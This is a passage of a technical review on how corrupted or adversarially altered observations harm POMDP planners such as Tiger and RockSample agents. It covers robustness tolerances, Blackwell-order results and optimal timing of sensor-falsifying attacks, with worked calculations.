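The losses look less severe than in Tiger, mainly because the rover earns 10 for leaving the map regardless of what it believes about the rocks. Under the opposite kernel, it drives almost straight to the exit, and nearly all of its return is that exit reward, discounted over about a dozen steps. Extra simulations and particles hardly helped because a longer search only finds a better plan for the belief the planner already has.

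Zhang and Zhu also tried to trace mistakes to individual readings. They recorded every check, whether the kernel had changed its result, and what the rover later did at that rock. They counted a changed reading as the cause of a mistake if the rover sampled a rock after a false "good", or visited a rock after a false "bad" and did not sample it. Of the changed readings followed by a visit to the rock, 51% led to a mistake under the weakening kernel, 76% under the random kernel and 98% under the opposite kernel. The low figure for the weakening kernel makes sense, since a later honest check can undo a false one. In 81 cases the rover received a false "bad" and sampled the rock anyway.

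This method finds sequences of events, which may not be causally linked. A rover may drive over a rock on its way somewhere else. It may also check one rock several times, so a single missed rock counts as several mistakes. To show that a false reading caused a mistake, one would have to replay the run with the same random numbers and only that reading restored to its original value.

The same counts show a more serious problem. The rover went on to sample the rock after 281 of 651 unchanged "good" readings but only 8 of 709 changed ones. A planner that relied on the sensor could not have told the two apart, because under the random kernel a "good" reading carries no information and the rover cannot know whether the kernel changed it.

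The returns support the same conclusion. The reported return under the random kernel is 15.7, which equals the exit reward of 10 plus an average of 0.57 good rocks at 10 each. That total includes no penalty for bad rocks, although a blinded rover should pick a bad rock about half the time. The planner must have been getting the true state of the rocks from somewhere other than the altered readings, possibly from the simulator it used for its search.

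The RockSample returns probably understate the harm from altered observations. If every check is false, a rover that doesn't know this should behave much like the baseline rover with good and bad rocks swapped, sampling about 1.3 bad rocks per run and finishing with an undiscounted return of about −3. Zhang and Zhu's rover instead ignored about 1,650 false reports of good rocks and left with 10 points.

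### Paying the agent to be deceived

In a last experiment, Zhang and Zhu gave the rover a reward of 1 each time it received a deceptive reading. The reward represented the cost of deception, which they credited to the rover because their model has no attacker to bear it. Under the random kernel, the rover made 36.1 checks per run, up from 5.5. Its undiscounted return rose from 15.30 to 41.33, well above the 23.70 of a rover with honest readings. Its discounted return rose from 8.63 to 13.85 but stayed below the honest rover's 15.21, because many of the added rewards came late.

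Zhang and Zhu describe this as the agent's growing attachment to the checking action, but the reward offers a simpler explanation. The random kernel changes about half of all readings, so each check earns an average reward of 0.5. With discounting, checking forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10, as much as leaving the map. The rover therefore had a good reason to keep checking, and the experiment is better evidence about the reward than about deception. A real attacker's expenses would not appear in the victim's reward.

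### What a planner gains from knowing the kernel

The fixed Tiger policies above all belong to unaware planners. An aware planner would choose a different policy under each kernel, and its return shows how much of the loss in return is unavoidable. A kernel can destroy information, which no planner can recover, and can also lead an unaware planner to misread what remains. The returns below are undiscounted, and the unaware planner always waits for a lead of two.

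| What happens to the growl | Unaware | Aware | Best policy for the aware planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 | 6.4 | Wait for a lead of two |
| Weakening kernel | −3.1 | −3.0 | Open after one growl |
| Random kernel | −9.0 | −5.0 | Guess at once |
| Every reading inverted | −21.8 | 6.4 | Wait for a lead of two, then open the door with more growls |
| Opposite kernel | −22.0 | 9.0 | Listen once, then open the door with the growl |

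Under the weakening kernel, almost all of the loss comes from missing information. Telling the planner about the kernel raises its return by 0.1, and only a better sensor would raise it further. Under the random kernel, a planner that knows the kernel skips the four listens but cannot guess any better. Under inversion, knowing the kernel recovers all 28 points. The opposite kernel gives the aware planner a perfect sensor, so it loses 1 for a single listen, gains 10, and does better than it would with unaltered growls.

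This makes one of Zhang and Zhu's Tiger results odd. They trained agents under the opposite kernel, where the door the agent believes is dangerous is always the safe one. An agent that learned from its actual rewards could have discovered this and earned about 9 per game. In 1,000 test games, no agent opened the safe door. Perhaps the training procedure calculated rewards from the agent's belief, in which case a false belief would never have led to a lower reward than the agent expected.

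Awareness gains little under the weakening kernel because the agent has to play. If the agent could decline to play for a return of 0, an aware planner facing weakened growls would do so, since its best expected return from playing is −3. An unaware planner would expect a return of 6.4, so it would play and average −3.1.

### Why the opposite kernel can help

A planner can get a higher expected return from a corrupted sensor than from an uncorrupted one. This appears to conflict with the mathematician David Blackwell's proof, in the early 1950s, that processing a signal cannot make it more useful to someone who knows how the processing works.

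A planner that receives honest readings can apply the kernel to each one itself, sampling at random if the kernel is random. It can then follow whatever policy is best for the altered readings and get the same average return as a planner that receives them from an attacker. The best expected return with honest readings is therefore at least as high as with altered ones, and it is higher if another policy makes better use of the honest readings.

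Krishnamurthy (2018), in *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP*, states the result for planning over many steps. A matrix represents each sensor, with a row for every state and a column for every observation. If, for every action, the altered matrix equals the honest matrix multiplied by a matrix of kernel probabilities, then the best possible return with the altered sensor is no higher than with the honest one, from any starting belief. The two returns can be equal. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) notes that reversible processing leaves a signal exactly as useful as before, so inversion does not reduce the aware planner's expected return.

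The theorem does not apply to the opposite kernel because that kernel depends on where the tiger is, so the planner could not run it on its own readings. The attacker adds information about the tiger that was not in the microphone's readings, and an aware planner can use it. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) likewise distinguishes altered readings that depend only on the original reading from the more general case where they also depend on the state.

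The theorem also does not always cover tampering with the surroundings. Krishnamurthy shows that the order of the matrices matters. If noise distorts the state before the sensor measures it, the unaltered sensor need not dominate the noisy one in Blackwell's sense. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* finds that distortion at this stage can even make a signal more useful for a particular decision. In Tiger, where the sensor is equally accurate on both sides, a disturbance that affects both sides equally has no such effect. In a larger problem, an analyst cannot assume that every disturbance reduces the best achievable return.

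Blackwell's guarantee also requires the planner to interpret its readings correctly, which a planner unaware of the alteration fails to do. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) studies agents that distort the correct posterior belief in some consistent way. It proves that Bayes' rule is the only updating rule of this kind under which more information never hurts and is always strictly useful for some decision. Agents that overreact, moving further from their prior belief than the evidence justifies, can do worse than with no information.

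In his example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other. The gamble is worth taking only if the agent's belief in the winning state is above 0.6. A signal should raise that belief from 0.5 to 0.5625, but the agent overreacts, moves to 0.625 and gambles. Under the correct belief, its expected loss is about 1.9. Without the signal, it would have chosen the safe action and lost nothing.

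An unaware planner under the weakening kernel overreacts in this way. Each growl should shift its log-odds by 0.41, but the planner shifts them by 1.73. In Tiger, an unaware planner that waits until one side leads by two growls does worse than guessing at once when the growls are right less than about 57% of the time. The weakening kernel leaves them right 60% of the time, so listening is still slightly better than guessing at once.

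Whitmeyer also discusses the reverse error, in which an agent's belief moves in the right direction but not far enough. Such an agent can waste information, but it can never end up worse off than with none. Updating cautiously is therefore attractive when a sensor may be weaker than it seems. It does not give the same protection against the opposite kernel, because the belief then moves in the wrong direction and even a small step can lead to a worse choice.

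### A wrong assumption about an honest sensor

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, isolate the loss in return from misinterpreting observations. They left the growls in Tiger unaltered, with an accuracy of 0.85, and changed the accuracy that the planner assumes. In their version, opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100 and ends the game. One planner maximises reward alone, and the other also receives a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about the state.

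Over 2,500 games per setting, the planner with the bonus found the safe door 99.4% of the time when it assumed an accuracy of 0.70, and 99.6% of the time when it assumed 0.80 or the correct 0.85. When it assumed 0.90 or 0.95, the figure fell to about 97%, and the average return fell from about 5.3 to about 4.

These results match two of the simple policies described earlier. A planner that waits for a lead of three growls is right 99.5% of the time, and one that waits for a lead of two is right 97.0% of the time. Their expected returns in this version are 5.2 and 4.0. Overestimating the sensor's accuracy lowers the lead the planner requires by one growl. Smaller errors don't reduce the expected return, because the required lead is a whole number and stays the same.

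Cooper and Velasquez also tried a diagnosis problem with four possible conditions and two tests, each right 80% of the time. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and an incorrect one loses 50. When the planner with the bonus correctly assumed 80% test accuracy, it was right 97.4% of the time, and assuming 75% made no real difference. When it assumed 65%, 85% or 90%, it was right only about 89% of the time. Repeating each test until one result led the other by three would produce almost exactly the higher success rate, and a lead of two would produce almost exactly the lower one.

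Their own comparison gives little support to their suggestion that the bonus protects a planner against overconfidence in its sensor. In Tiger, with an assumed accuracy of 0.95, the planner without the bonus did almost as well as the planner with it (97.0% against 97.2%). In the diagnosis problem, overconfidence lowered the performance of the planner with the bonus to the level that the other planner had with or without overconfidence.

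These losses are small compared with Zhang and Zhu's results. In Tiger, a planner that assumes its sensor is 95% accurate when it is actually 85% accurate loses about a quarter of its return, because the sensor still provides the same information and the planner only misjudges how reliable it is. A real loss of accuracy reduces the return more. Kraske and colleagues, who compute the most damaging readings for a fixed policy, find that a Tiger policy can lose 85% of its value when the probabilities of its readings shift by less than 0.05, while their RockSample policy never loses more than about 35%.

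## How much distortion a given policy can tolerate

Zhang and Zhu chose a distortion and measured the loss. A designer about to deploy a planner usually knows how much loss is acceptable but not how far the sensor will drift. Kraske and colleagues formalize this case as the Policy Observation Robustness Problem. Given a finished policy, a model of the world and an acceptable loss Δ, the task is to find the largest deviation δ for which the policy loses no more than Δ under every observation model within δ of the assumed one.

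### Which observation models count as close

Let O be the assumed observation model. Another model O′ is within δ of it if, for every observation o, action a and state s′:

|O′(o|s′,a) − O(o|s′,a)| ≤ δ

O′(o|s′,a) = 0 wherever O(o|s′,a) = 0

Σₒ O′(o|s′,a) = 1

A further condition can keep every possible observation above a small minimum probability, which Kraske and colleagues set to 0 in some runs and 0.01 in others. All the probabilities may change at once, each by up to δ. In Tiger, with a δ of 0.05, a growl's accuracy can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90, and it can differ between the two sides. The weakening kernel corresponds to a δ of 0.25, the random kernel to 0.35 and the opposite kernel to 0.85.

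The second condition excludes observations that were impossible under the original model. It suits finite-state controllers, which have no edge to follow after such an observation, but it leaves out some real faults. For example, if the designer believed that a sensor never gives false alarms, the resulting δ offers no protection against them.

The limit also applies to each situation separately, not on average. An attacker who leaves 99 of 100 growls alone but always reverses the decisive one causes a very large deviation at that moment, so a small δ does not cover the attack.

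The problem has two variants, one for fixed and one for history-dependent distortion. In the second, O′ may differ after every history, as long as it stays within δ. Fixed distortions are a special case of this, so the tolerance for history-dependent distortion is never larger than the tolerance for fixed distortion. A designer who computes only the history-dependent tolerance is therefore safe in both cases, though perhaps too cautious if the distortion is fixed.

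### Robust Interval Search

Kraske and colleagues solve both variants with an algorithm they call Robust Interval Search. It relies on the fact that a larger δ allows every model that a smaller δ allowed, plus some new ones. The worst-case value of the policy can therefore only fall or stay the same as δ grows. If a loss is unacceptable at one δ, it is unacceptable at every larger δ, so there is a single crossing point and the algorithm can find it by bisection:

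1. Compute the value of the policy under the assumed model.
2. Compute its worst-case value at δ = 1. If the loss is acceptable even there, return 1.
3. Otherwise, start with the interval from 0 to 1 and compute the worst-case value at its midpoint.
4. If the loss is acceptable, the midpoint becomes the new lower end of the interval. If not, it becomes the new upper end.
5. Repeat until the interval is short enough, then return the lower end, which has always passed the test.

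Each round halves the interval, so 24 rounds are enough for the experiments' tolerance of 10⁻⁷. Nearly all the computation goes into finding the worst-case value at each midpoint.

A controller running in a POMDP forms a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states with known probabilities. Each state of the chain pairs a state of the world with a node of the controller. The usual construction computes each transition probability by multiplying the probability of the world's move by the probability of the observation that moves the controller. Putting intervals on these products causes a problem, because a solver could choose values that add up to 1 but do not correspond to any valid set of observation probabilities.

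Kraske and colleagues therefore split each step in two. First the world state changes, with fixed probabilities, and then the observation arrives and the controller moves to its next node, with probabilities that may vary by δ. Each half is discounted by the square root of the original discount. The solver then works backwards through the chain. At each pair of world state and node, it assigns the successor nodes with the lowest values as much probability as the intervals allow.

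The published construction lets the total probability of each edge vary by only δ, which can be too little when several observations lead along the same edge. For example, if two observations lead along each of two edges, both observations on one edge can gain δ while both on the other lose δ, so each edge's total changes by 2δ. The published experiments are unaffected because their sensors never have more than two possible readings in any state. Sensors with more possible readings would require wider intervals.

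### Why the harder-looking case is easier to compute

The history-dependent variant can be solved in polynomial time, even though an attacker who can react to the whole history has far more options than one who must choose a single distortion in advance. One reason is that a controller's only memory is its current node. Two histories that lead to the same node lead to the same future behaviour, so an attacker who knows the node and the true state gains nothing from knowing the rest of the history. Kraske and colleagues prove this for finite and infinite horizons, so the analysis only has to consider a finite number of nodes instead of an endless number of histories.

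The other reason is that the solver can pick the worst observation probabilities at one node without restricting its choice at another. The whole calculation then becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

With a fixed distortion, the same unknown probability appears at every node that takes the same action in the same state. Changing it may lower the value at one node and raise it at another, so the solver has to consider all the nodes together. Kraske and colleagues show that their algorithm for this variant cannot run in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Their best upper bound on its running time is exponential in the number of unknown probabilities.

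The running times show this difference. For history-dependent distortion, an 8 × 8 RockSample with 16,385 states and a 47-node controller gave a chain of about 1.5 million states, and the search took 31 minutes on a desktop computer. For fixed distortion, a 7 × 7 map took almost three and a half hours, although only two of its 43,008 unknown probabilities affected the result. On a version of Tiger limited to six steps, where ten probabilities affected the result, the fixed-distortion search ran out of memory at 23 gigabytes, while the history-dependent search took about a hundredth of a second.

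### Results on three standard problems

The third test problem, besides Tiger and RockSample, is the Baby problem, in which a caregiver decides whether to feed a baby based on its crying, an unreliable sign of hunger. The table gives the largest history-dependent deviation that each policy tolerates for a given loss of value.

| Acceptable loss | Tiger | Baby | RockSample, 5 × 5 with three rocks |
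|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.0268 | 0.1413 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.1405 | 0.7063 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 0.2622 | any |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 0.4980 | any |

In RockSample, no allowed distortion reduces the policy's performance by more than 34.8%. To check the search, Kraske and colleagues drew at least 100,000 random models from the extremes of each set, and none reduced performance more than the one the algorithm had found.

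The random check included fixed distortions, and in all three problems the worst of these did as much damage as the worst history-dependent one. In Tiger, this is because making the growl less accurate is the most harmful change at every node, so an attacker gains nothing by adapting to the history.

### Why Tiger tolerates so little

The result depends heavily on the penalty for opening the tiger's door, which Kraske and colleagues do not state. Their experiments use the software package POMDPs.jl. JuliaPOMDP's *Explicit POMDP Interface*, a guide to that package, sets the penalty at 100, and an example on JuliaHub uses the same penalty with a discount factor of 0.95.

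A hand calculation confirms that these are the right values. Take the controller that waits for a lead of two growls, in the version of the game that continues after each door. If a growl is right with probability q, the value from an even belief is

V = [−1.95 + 0.9025 (10q² − 100(1 − q)²)] / [1 − 0.9025 (0.95 + 0.1q(1 − q))]

At q = 0.85, V is 19.37. Lowering q by 0.0149 reduces V to 14.5, a loss of 25%, and lowering it by 0.0469 reduces V to 2.9, a loss of 85%. Both results match the table. With a penalty of 20 and everything else unchanged, the same controller would lose 25% at a deviation of about 0.052, three and a half times as large.

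The policy is fragile because a rare mistake with a very large penalty almost cancels its gains. After subtracting the penalties for listening for growls, the agent's undiscounted reward averages about 4 per door, while a wrong door gives 110 less than a right one. The deviation of 0.0149 raises the share of wrong doors only from 3.0% to 3.8%. An attacker can do this by reversing one correct growl in 57.

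It would also be hard to confirm that a real sensor is within this tolerance. A tester who knows the tiger's position would need about 2,200 growls from each side to estimate an accuracy of 0.85 to within 0.0149 with 95% confidence.

Mistakes lose less reward in the Baby problem. In its usual form, feeding reduces the reward by 5 and each step of hunger reduces it by 10. A caregiver who wrongly waits can still feed the baby at the next step.

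### Why RockSample tolerates so much

The explanation is partly the exit reward of 10, which no false reading can take away, and partly the rule against observations that were impossible before.

In runs without discounting, Kraske and colleagues computed the fixed distortion that reduces performance by 10% on maps from 3 × 3 with three rocks to 7 × 7 with seven. The tolerances were 0.248, 0.298, 0.348, 0.398 and 0.448, an increase of almost exactly 0.05 for each extra rock.

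These numbers fit a simple account of what the controller does. Suppose it checks every rock but one while standing on it, where the model treats the sensor as infallible, and checks the last one from the next square, where a reading is right 98.3% of the time. Half the rocks are good, so each infallible check earns 5 on average, and the fallible one earns 4.83. With three rocks, the total is

10 + 5 + 5 + 4.83 = 24.83

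A wrong reading at the last rock reduces the reward by 10, because the rover either misses a good rock or samples a bad one. Lowering the accuracy of that check by δ therefore reduces the expected reward by 10δ, and the loss reaches 10% of 24.83 when δ is 0.248. The same calculation reproduces the other four tolerances to within 0.001. The number of unknown probabilities also fits this explanation, because it equals the number of state-check combinations, excluding those in which the rover is standing on the rock it checks.

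The set of allowed models excludes any that alter the infallible checks, so the search leaves those checks intact even at δ = 1. The tolerance grows with the map only because each new rock adds 5 points that the distortion cannot affect. If someone falsified every check, including those at the rocks, the same controller would sample only bad rocks and finish with 10 − 15 = −5, a loss of about 120%. The 34.8% limit is correct for the problem that Kraske and colleagues defined, but it does not mean that a RockSample rover can survive any attack on its sensor.

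A model of cancer screening shows a similar limit without this complication. Kraske and colleagues found that a policy worth 98.5 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) loses at most about 48 of them, however bad the test becomes. Most patients in the model are healthy, and the policy waits at least four steps before it tests anyone.

### A rover that must judge sand

In another example, a rover earns a reward of 1 for reaching its target, either through a sandy corridor or by a longer route with a penalty of 0.1. It can cross sand that is large-grained and smooth, or small-grained and angular, but gets stuck in the other two combinations. It measures grain size and texture, each with 99% accuracy. For a loss of 20%, the tolerated deviation is 0.2, which would lower the accuracy of each measurement to 79%.

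Nearly all of that loss comes from misjudging dangerous sand as safe. In 10,000 simulated runs under the worst model, a rover that made this mistake drove in and never reached the target, while one that misjudged safe sand took the long route more often but still arrived.

A smaller version of this problem shows how fixed and history-dependent distortion differ. Suppose the sand is large-grained and angular, so the rover should go around. If the rover has read the size correctly, an attacker who wants it to enter the sand can make it misread the texture as smooth. But if it has already misread the size as small, an angular reading sends it into the sand, so the attacker wants the texture measurement to be correct. A history-dependent attacker can corrupt the texture measurement in the first case and leave it accurate in the second. A fixed distortion has to use the same texture accuracy in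 both cases, so it helps the rover in one of them.

The policy's worst-case value at a deviation of 0.1 is 0.847 under history-dependent distortion and 0.852 under fixed distortion, compared with 0.940 with honest sensors. If a 10% loss in value is acceptable, the policy can tolerate a deviation of 0.101 under history-dependent distortion and 0.108 under fixed distortion. Kraske and colleagues built this example to show the gap between the two variants, but the gap is still small. They note that the variants often give very similar answers and leave the reason as an open question.

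### Measuring more to tolerate more

In the part-inspection case, half of all parts are faulty, and a machine reports "pass" or "fail" for each part. One policy is designed for a machine with 99% accuracy, and another for a machine with 90.2% accuracy. Each policy lets through about one faulty part in 100 when used with the machine it was designed for.

The second policy has to combine several readings to do this, since a single reading would let through almost ten in 100 faulty parts. The simplest rule with the right error rate is to accept a part only after it passes twice in a row. A faulty part does so with probability 0.098², or about 1%. Suppose the factory can tolerate accepting five in 100 faulty parts. A policy that relies on one reading reaches that limit when the machine is wrong 5% of the time, while the two-pass rule reaches it at 22%. The calculation by Kraske and colleagues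 gives the same ranking. The policy for the weaker machine tolerates much more error until the acceptable loss approaches the point where every faulty part gets through.

Extra readings do not always help this much. In the earlier Tiger example, requiring a larger lead lost more reward through listening than it gained through accuracy under the weakening kernel. The inspection model does not penalize taking readings or throwing away good parts, so a policy that rejected every part would score perfectly under any distortion. A tolerance is only meaningful if the reward includes everything the designer cares about.

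### Bounds that need no particular policy

Robust Interval Search applies to one finished controller. Other work bounds the loss before a policy exists, using only the distance between the assumed and true models.

The early results concern continuity, meaning whether the loss vanishes as the error does. In *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, Kara and Yüksel (2018) proved that the best expected cost changes continuously with the starting belief when the error is measured in total variation, but continuity can fail under a weaker notion of distance. *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control* (2018) deals with wrong transition models. Demirci and colleagues point out that most such results show that a policy becomes nearly optimal as the model approaches the truth, but not how quickly.

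Demirci and colleagues supply explicit bounds for two kinds of planner. One uses a policy computed for the wrong model but updates its belief with the right one. The other, like the unaware planner, uses the wrong model for both. If the unaware planner starts with the right belief, it loses at most

2L [γ/(1 − γ)² + 1/((1 − γ)(1 − γK))] × (3D/2)(d_T + d_O), where L = K₁/(1 − γK)

Here γ is the discount factor, D is the largest distance between two states, and K₁ is the most the reward can change per unit of distance. The errors in the transition and observation models are d_T and d_O, each measured as the largest sum of absolute differences in probability. K limits how much one step can magnify the difference between two beliefs.

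The bound holds only if γK is below 1. An unaware planner makes a new error with every update, and each update multiplies its old errors by at most K. If K is small, the old errors fade and the total stays limited, but the proof does not rule out a buildup when K is large.

The Tiger problem fails this condition. The tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, and the formula gives K = 2.4. With a discount factor of 0.95, γK is 2.28, so the theorem gives no bound, even though the actual loss from a small error in accuracy is limited and easy to calculate.

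The bound is also very loose where it does apply. Suppose the tiger switched doors with probability 0.4 before each growl, and the agent heard a growl after every action. Then K would be 0.48. If the planner assumed an accuracy of 0.86 when the truth was 0.85, even the sharper of the two published bounds would allow a loss of about 675, while even an agent that opened the safe door at every step would earn only 200 in total.

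Such a bound therefore helps little in deciding whether a particular sensor is good enough, but it is more useful for simplifying a model. Demirci and colleagues apply their results to continuous problems that a designer has divided into a finite number of states and observations. Where their conditions hold, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to the size of the divisions. Their bounds also cover errors in the transition model, which Kraske and colleagues assume is correct.

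Robust Interval Search gives a designer with a finished controller a much more precise guarantee, but only for that controller, starting belief and reward. The method does not directly apply to a planner like POMCP, which computes its actions online and has no finite controller to analyse.

Both approaches measure distortion by changes in probability, which can correspond poorly to the size of the change in a reading. The two are closely related, however, for a sensor with Gaussian noise. A calibration drift of one tenth of the noise's standard deviation changes the probability of any set of readings by at most four percentage points, according to a formula in Demirci and colleagues.

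For other sensors there may be no such relation, and an attacker who can make only tiny changes to a reading may still be able to remove all the information in it. Demirci and colleagues describe a sensor whose readings lie between 0 and 1, a range divided into many narrow strips. Readings in the odd strips occur only in one state and readings in the even strips only in the other, so each reading reveals the state. Moving the readings by no more than about the width of a strip can spread them evenly over the whole range in both states, so that they no longer distinguish one state from the other.

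## How an attacker chooses which observations to alter

The search by Kraske and colleagues finds the worst sensor within a fixed distance of the assumed one. An attacker may instead be limited to altering a few readings, but free to choose when and by how much. It then has to weigh the harm a false reading would do now against the greater harm one might do later. The planner faces the same kind of choice when it decides whether to listen again.

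### Attacking a fixed policy is a planning problem

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, give a general account of how an attacker chooses its alterations. They call the agent under attack the victim and divide each time step into four moments: the world enters a state, the victim receives an observation, the world receives an action, and the victim receives a reward. An attacker may interfere at any of these moments. One that can alter only observations acts once per step. It sees the true state s and the real observation o, then passes on an observation o′ from an allowed set B(s,o). This set reflects the attacker's constraints, such as the limits of its equipment or the need to look plausible. If B(s,o) contains only o, the attacker cannot change the observation.

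The attacker has its own reward. It could be the victim's reward with the sign reversed, or 1 each time the victim takes an action the attacker wants.

Once the victim's policy is fixed, the victim is part of the attacker's environment. The attacker knows how likely each action is after each false observation, and how likely each next state is after each action. Nothing relevant is hidden from the attacker, so its problem is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the decision-maker sees the state. McMahan and colleagues call it the meta-MDP and prove that an optimal policy for it is an optimal attack. The attacker never needs to randomize. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the same construction for agents with safety limits. The attacker's action there is to pick a false state, and a large penalty keeps that choice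 within the allowed range.

Solving an MDP takes time polynomial in its size, and the meta-MDP is only polynomially larger than the victim's problem, so an attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time. An attacker that knows neither the world's probabilities nor the victim's policy can still learn the attack by interfering with the same policy over a polynomial number of runs.

McMahan and colleagues tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with a time limit of 20 steps. The victim earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. Without an attack, it scores 3. The attacker could act only in two unmonitored corners of the map, but it reduced the score to −100 by giving the victim false positions there. An attacker that could move the victim to another cell reduced the score only to 0, because the victim could see its true position and walked straight out of the lava.

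### When the victim has a belief

The victim in that experiment chooses its action from the current observation alone, so the attacker needs to know only the true state and that observation. A belief-based planner's action also depends on earlier observations, through its belief, so the attacker's state must include that belief. In Tiger, for example, a growl on the left can lead to different actions depending on whether the planner has already heard one there.

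Let b be the victim's belief before the next reading arrives. The most harm that the attacker can still do is

W(s,b,o) = max over o′ in B(s,o) of [ −R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) Σ_z O(z|s′,a) W(s′,b′,z) ]

where b′ is the victim's belief after it updates on the false reading o′, a is the action that its policy chooses at b′, and z is the next real reading. Through b′, the false reading affects both the current action and later ones.

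The victim computes its belief b from its own actions and the readings it receives. The attacker knows both, so it can track b if it also has the victim's observation model. POMCP's simulations are random, so against POMCP the attacker can work out only how likely the victim is to take each action.

In an appendix, McMahan and colleagues add the victim's memory to the attacker's state in the same way. The attacker can then compute the attack in time polynomial in the size of a table that lists the victim's action after every history it can remember. However, a victim that remembers 20 readings from a two-valued sensor needs a table of about a million rows, and one that remembers 40 needs about a trillion. The attack is easy to compute when the victim's memory has a compact form, such as a finite-state controller. The attacker then needs only the controller's current node, as in the analysis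 by Kraske and colleagues.

If the total number of alterations is limited, the attacker must also keep count of how many it has left, because the set B(s,o) depends only on the present situation.

### One false growl in Tiger

The Tiger planner in this example opens a door once one side leads by two growls. The attacker knows where the tiger is, hears each real growl, and can reverse one growl per game. The attacker's state consists of the tiger's side, the lead in the planner's count, the latest growl, and whether the attacker has used its reversal. That makes 24 combinations, few enough to solve the problem by hand.

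The lead is the number of correct growls minus the number of wrong ones. The planner opens the right door at +2 and the wrong one at −2. Without any alteration, a planner at a lead of 0 has a 3.0% chance of opening the wrong door. At −1, the next growl is wrong with probability 0.15, which makes the planner open the wrong door. Otherwise it returns to 0, so its total chance of error is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.030 = 0.176. At +1, a wrong growl returns it to 0, so its chance of error is 0.15 × 0.030 = 0.005.

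Reversing a correct growl lowers the lead by one instead of raising it. The harm depends on when the attacker does it:

| Planner's lead when a correct growl arrives | Wrong door if the growl passes | Wrong door if the attacker reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0 | 0.5% | 17.6% |
| −1 | 3.0% | 100% |

Each of the three reversals sets the planner's log-odds back by two growls' worth of evidence, but they raise its chance of opening the wrong door by different amounts: 3, 17 and 97 percentage points.

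The attacker would most like to find the planner at −1, but it can't count on that. Suppose the first growl is correct. Reversing it gives a 17.6% chance of a wrong door. If the attacker lets it pass, the planner moves to +1, and from there even the best use of the alteration gives only 7.1%. So the attacker should reverse it at once. If the first growl happens to be wrong, the planner moves to −1 without any help. The attacker still has its alteration, and the next growl will open the wrong door whether it is a real error or a reversed one. The best attack is therefore to reverse the first correct growl, whenever it comes, and the planner opens the wrong door with probability

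0.85 × 0.176 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.299

One false growl raises the error rate from 3% to 30%. The planner's undiscounted return falls from 6.4 to −2.9, almost the same drop as under the weakening kernel, which degrades every growl in the game.

Other ways of spending the alterations do worse, some of them much worse:

| What the attacker does | Wrong door |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% |
| Reverses one growl, the one that would open the right door | 6% |
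| Reverses the first growl without knowing whether it is correct | 15% |
| Reverses one correct growl, but only at a lead of −1 | 17% |
| Reverses one correct growl, but only at a lead of 0 | 20% |
| Reverses up to ten growls, each of which would open the right door | 29% |
| Reverses the first correct growl | 30% |
| Reverses the first two correct growls | 100% |

In the tiger problem, ten badly timed alterations do slightly less harm than one well-timed alteration. Each badly timed one stops the planner just before it opens the right door and resets its belief to 50/50. The planner then listens to unaltered growls again, with the usual 3% chance of opening the wrong door, so the ten alterations add at most ten such chances.

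A short-sighted attacker might alter a growl only when this changes what the planner does next. It would never alter a growl when the planner's belief is even, because the planner will listen again either way, and it would reach 20% instead of 30%. McMahan and colleagues note that early attacks on learned agents also aimed at immediate damage, and later ones began to take future value into account.

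The number of alterations still matters. An attacker allowed two can make the first two growls wrong, which guarantees the result.

### Why the defence is harder to compute

The planner can respond by changing its policy. McMahan and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which the planner commits to a policy and the attacker sees it and responds as well as it can. The planner looks for the policy with the best return after that response. Preparing for one known attack isn't enough, since the attacker can switch to another, or lie about its method to lure the planner into a bad policy.

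This game is easy to solve in a small version where the Tiger planner chooses only how large a lead to wait for, and the attacker then makes the best use of its one reversal. A lead of one gives a return of −21, because the attacker makes the first growl wrong. A lead of two gives −2.9, three gives 1.3 and four gives 1.1, so three is the best choice. If there is no attacker, this protection lowers the planner's return by 0.8, from 6.4 to 5.6. Waiting longer helps here, unlike under the permanent kernels, because the attacker runs out of alterations and the later growls are unaltered.

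McMahan and colleagues prove that in the general case, where the victim can choose any policy and the attacker can alter observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard. It remains NP-hard if both sides may use only the current observation.

The proof starts from any POMDP in which each state always produces the same observation, and allows the attacker only that observation in each state. The attacker then has no choices and behaves exactly like the sensor, so finding the best defence against it is the same as solving the POMDP, which was already NP-hard. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much harder the problem becomes when the attacker has real choices, and it is less discouraging than it sounds for someone who already accepts approximate methods for large POMDPs.

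The paper's fast defence algorithms require a victim that sees the true state and an attacker that cannot falsify it, so they do not apply to any planner discussed here. The victim on the lava grid did find a complete defence by taking a path between the two corners it knew were unmonitored, and it still scored 3. A Tiger planner cannot avoid the attacker this way, because it hears every growl through the same microphone.

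### Leading a robot to a decoy

An attacker may want to steer the victim to a particular place. In the motivating example of *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025), a ground robot that navigates by beacons is trying to enter a protected area. The defenders swap the colors of some beacons so that the robot drives to a guard tower instead.

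Unlike the attacker in Tiger, this one chooses a single relabelling of the readings before the robot sets out. The robot then receives the false label every time the real reading occurs. Each change has a weight, and the total weight must stay within a limit. The attacker doesn't need to watch the robot, but it must know the map, the movement probabilities and the robot's finite-state controller in advance.

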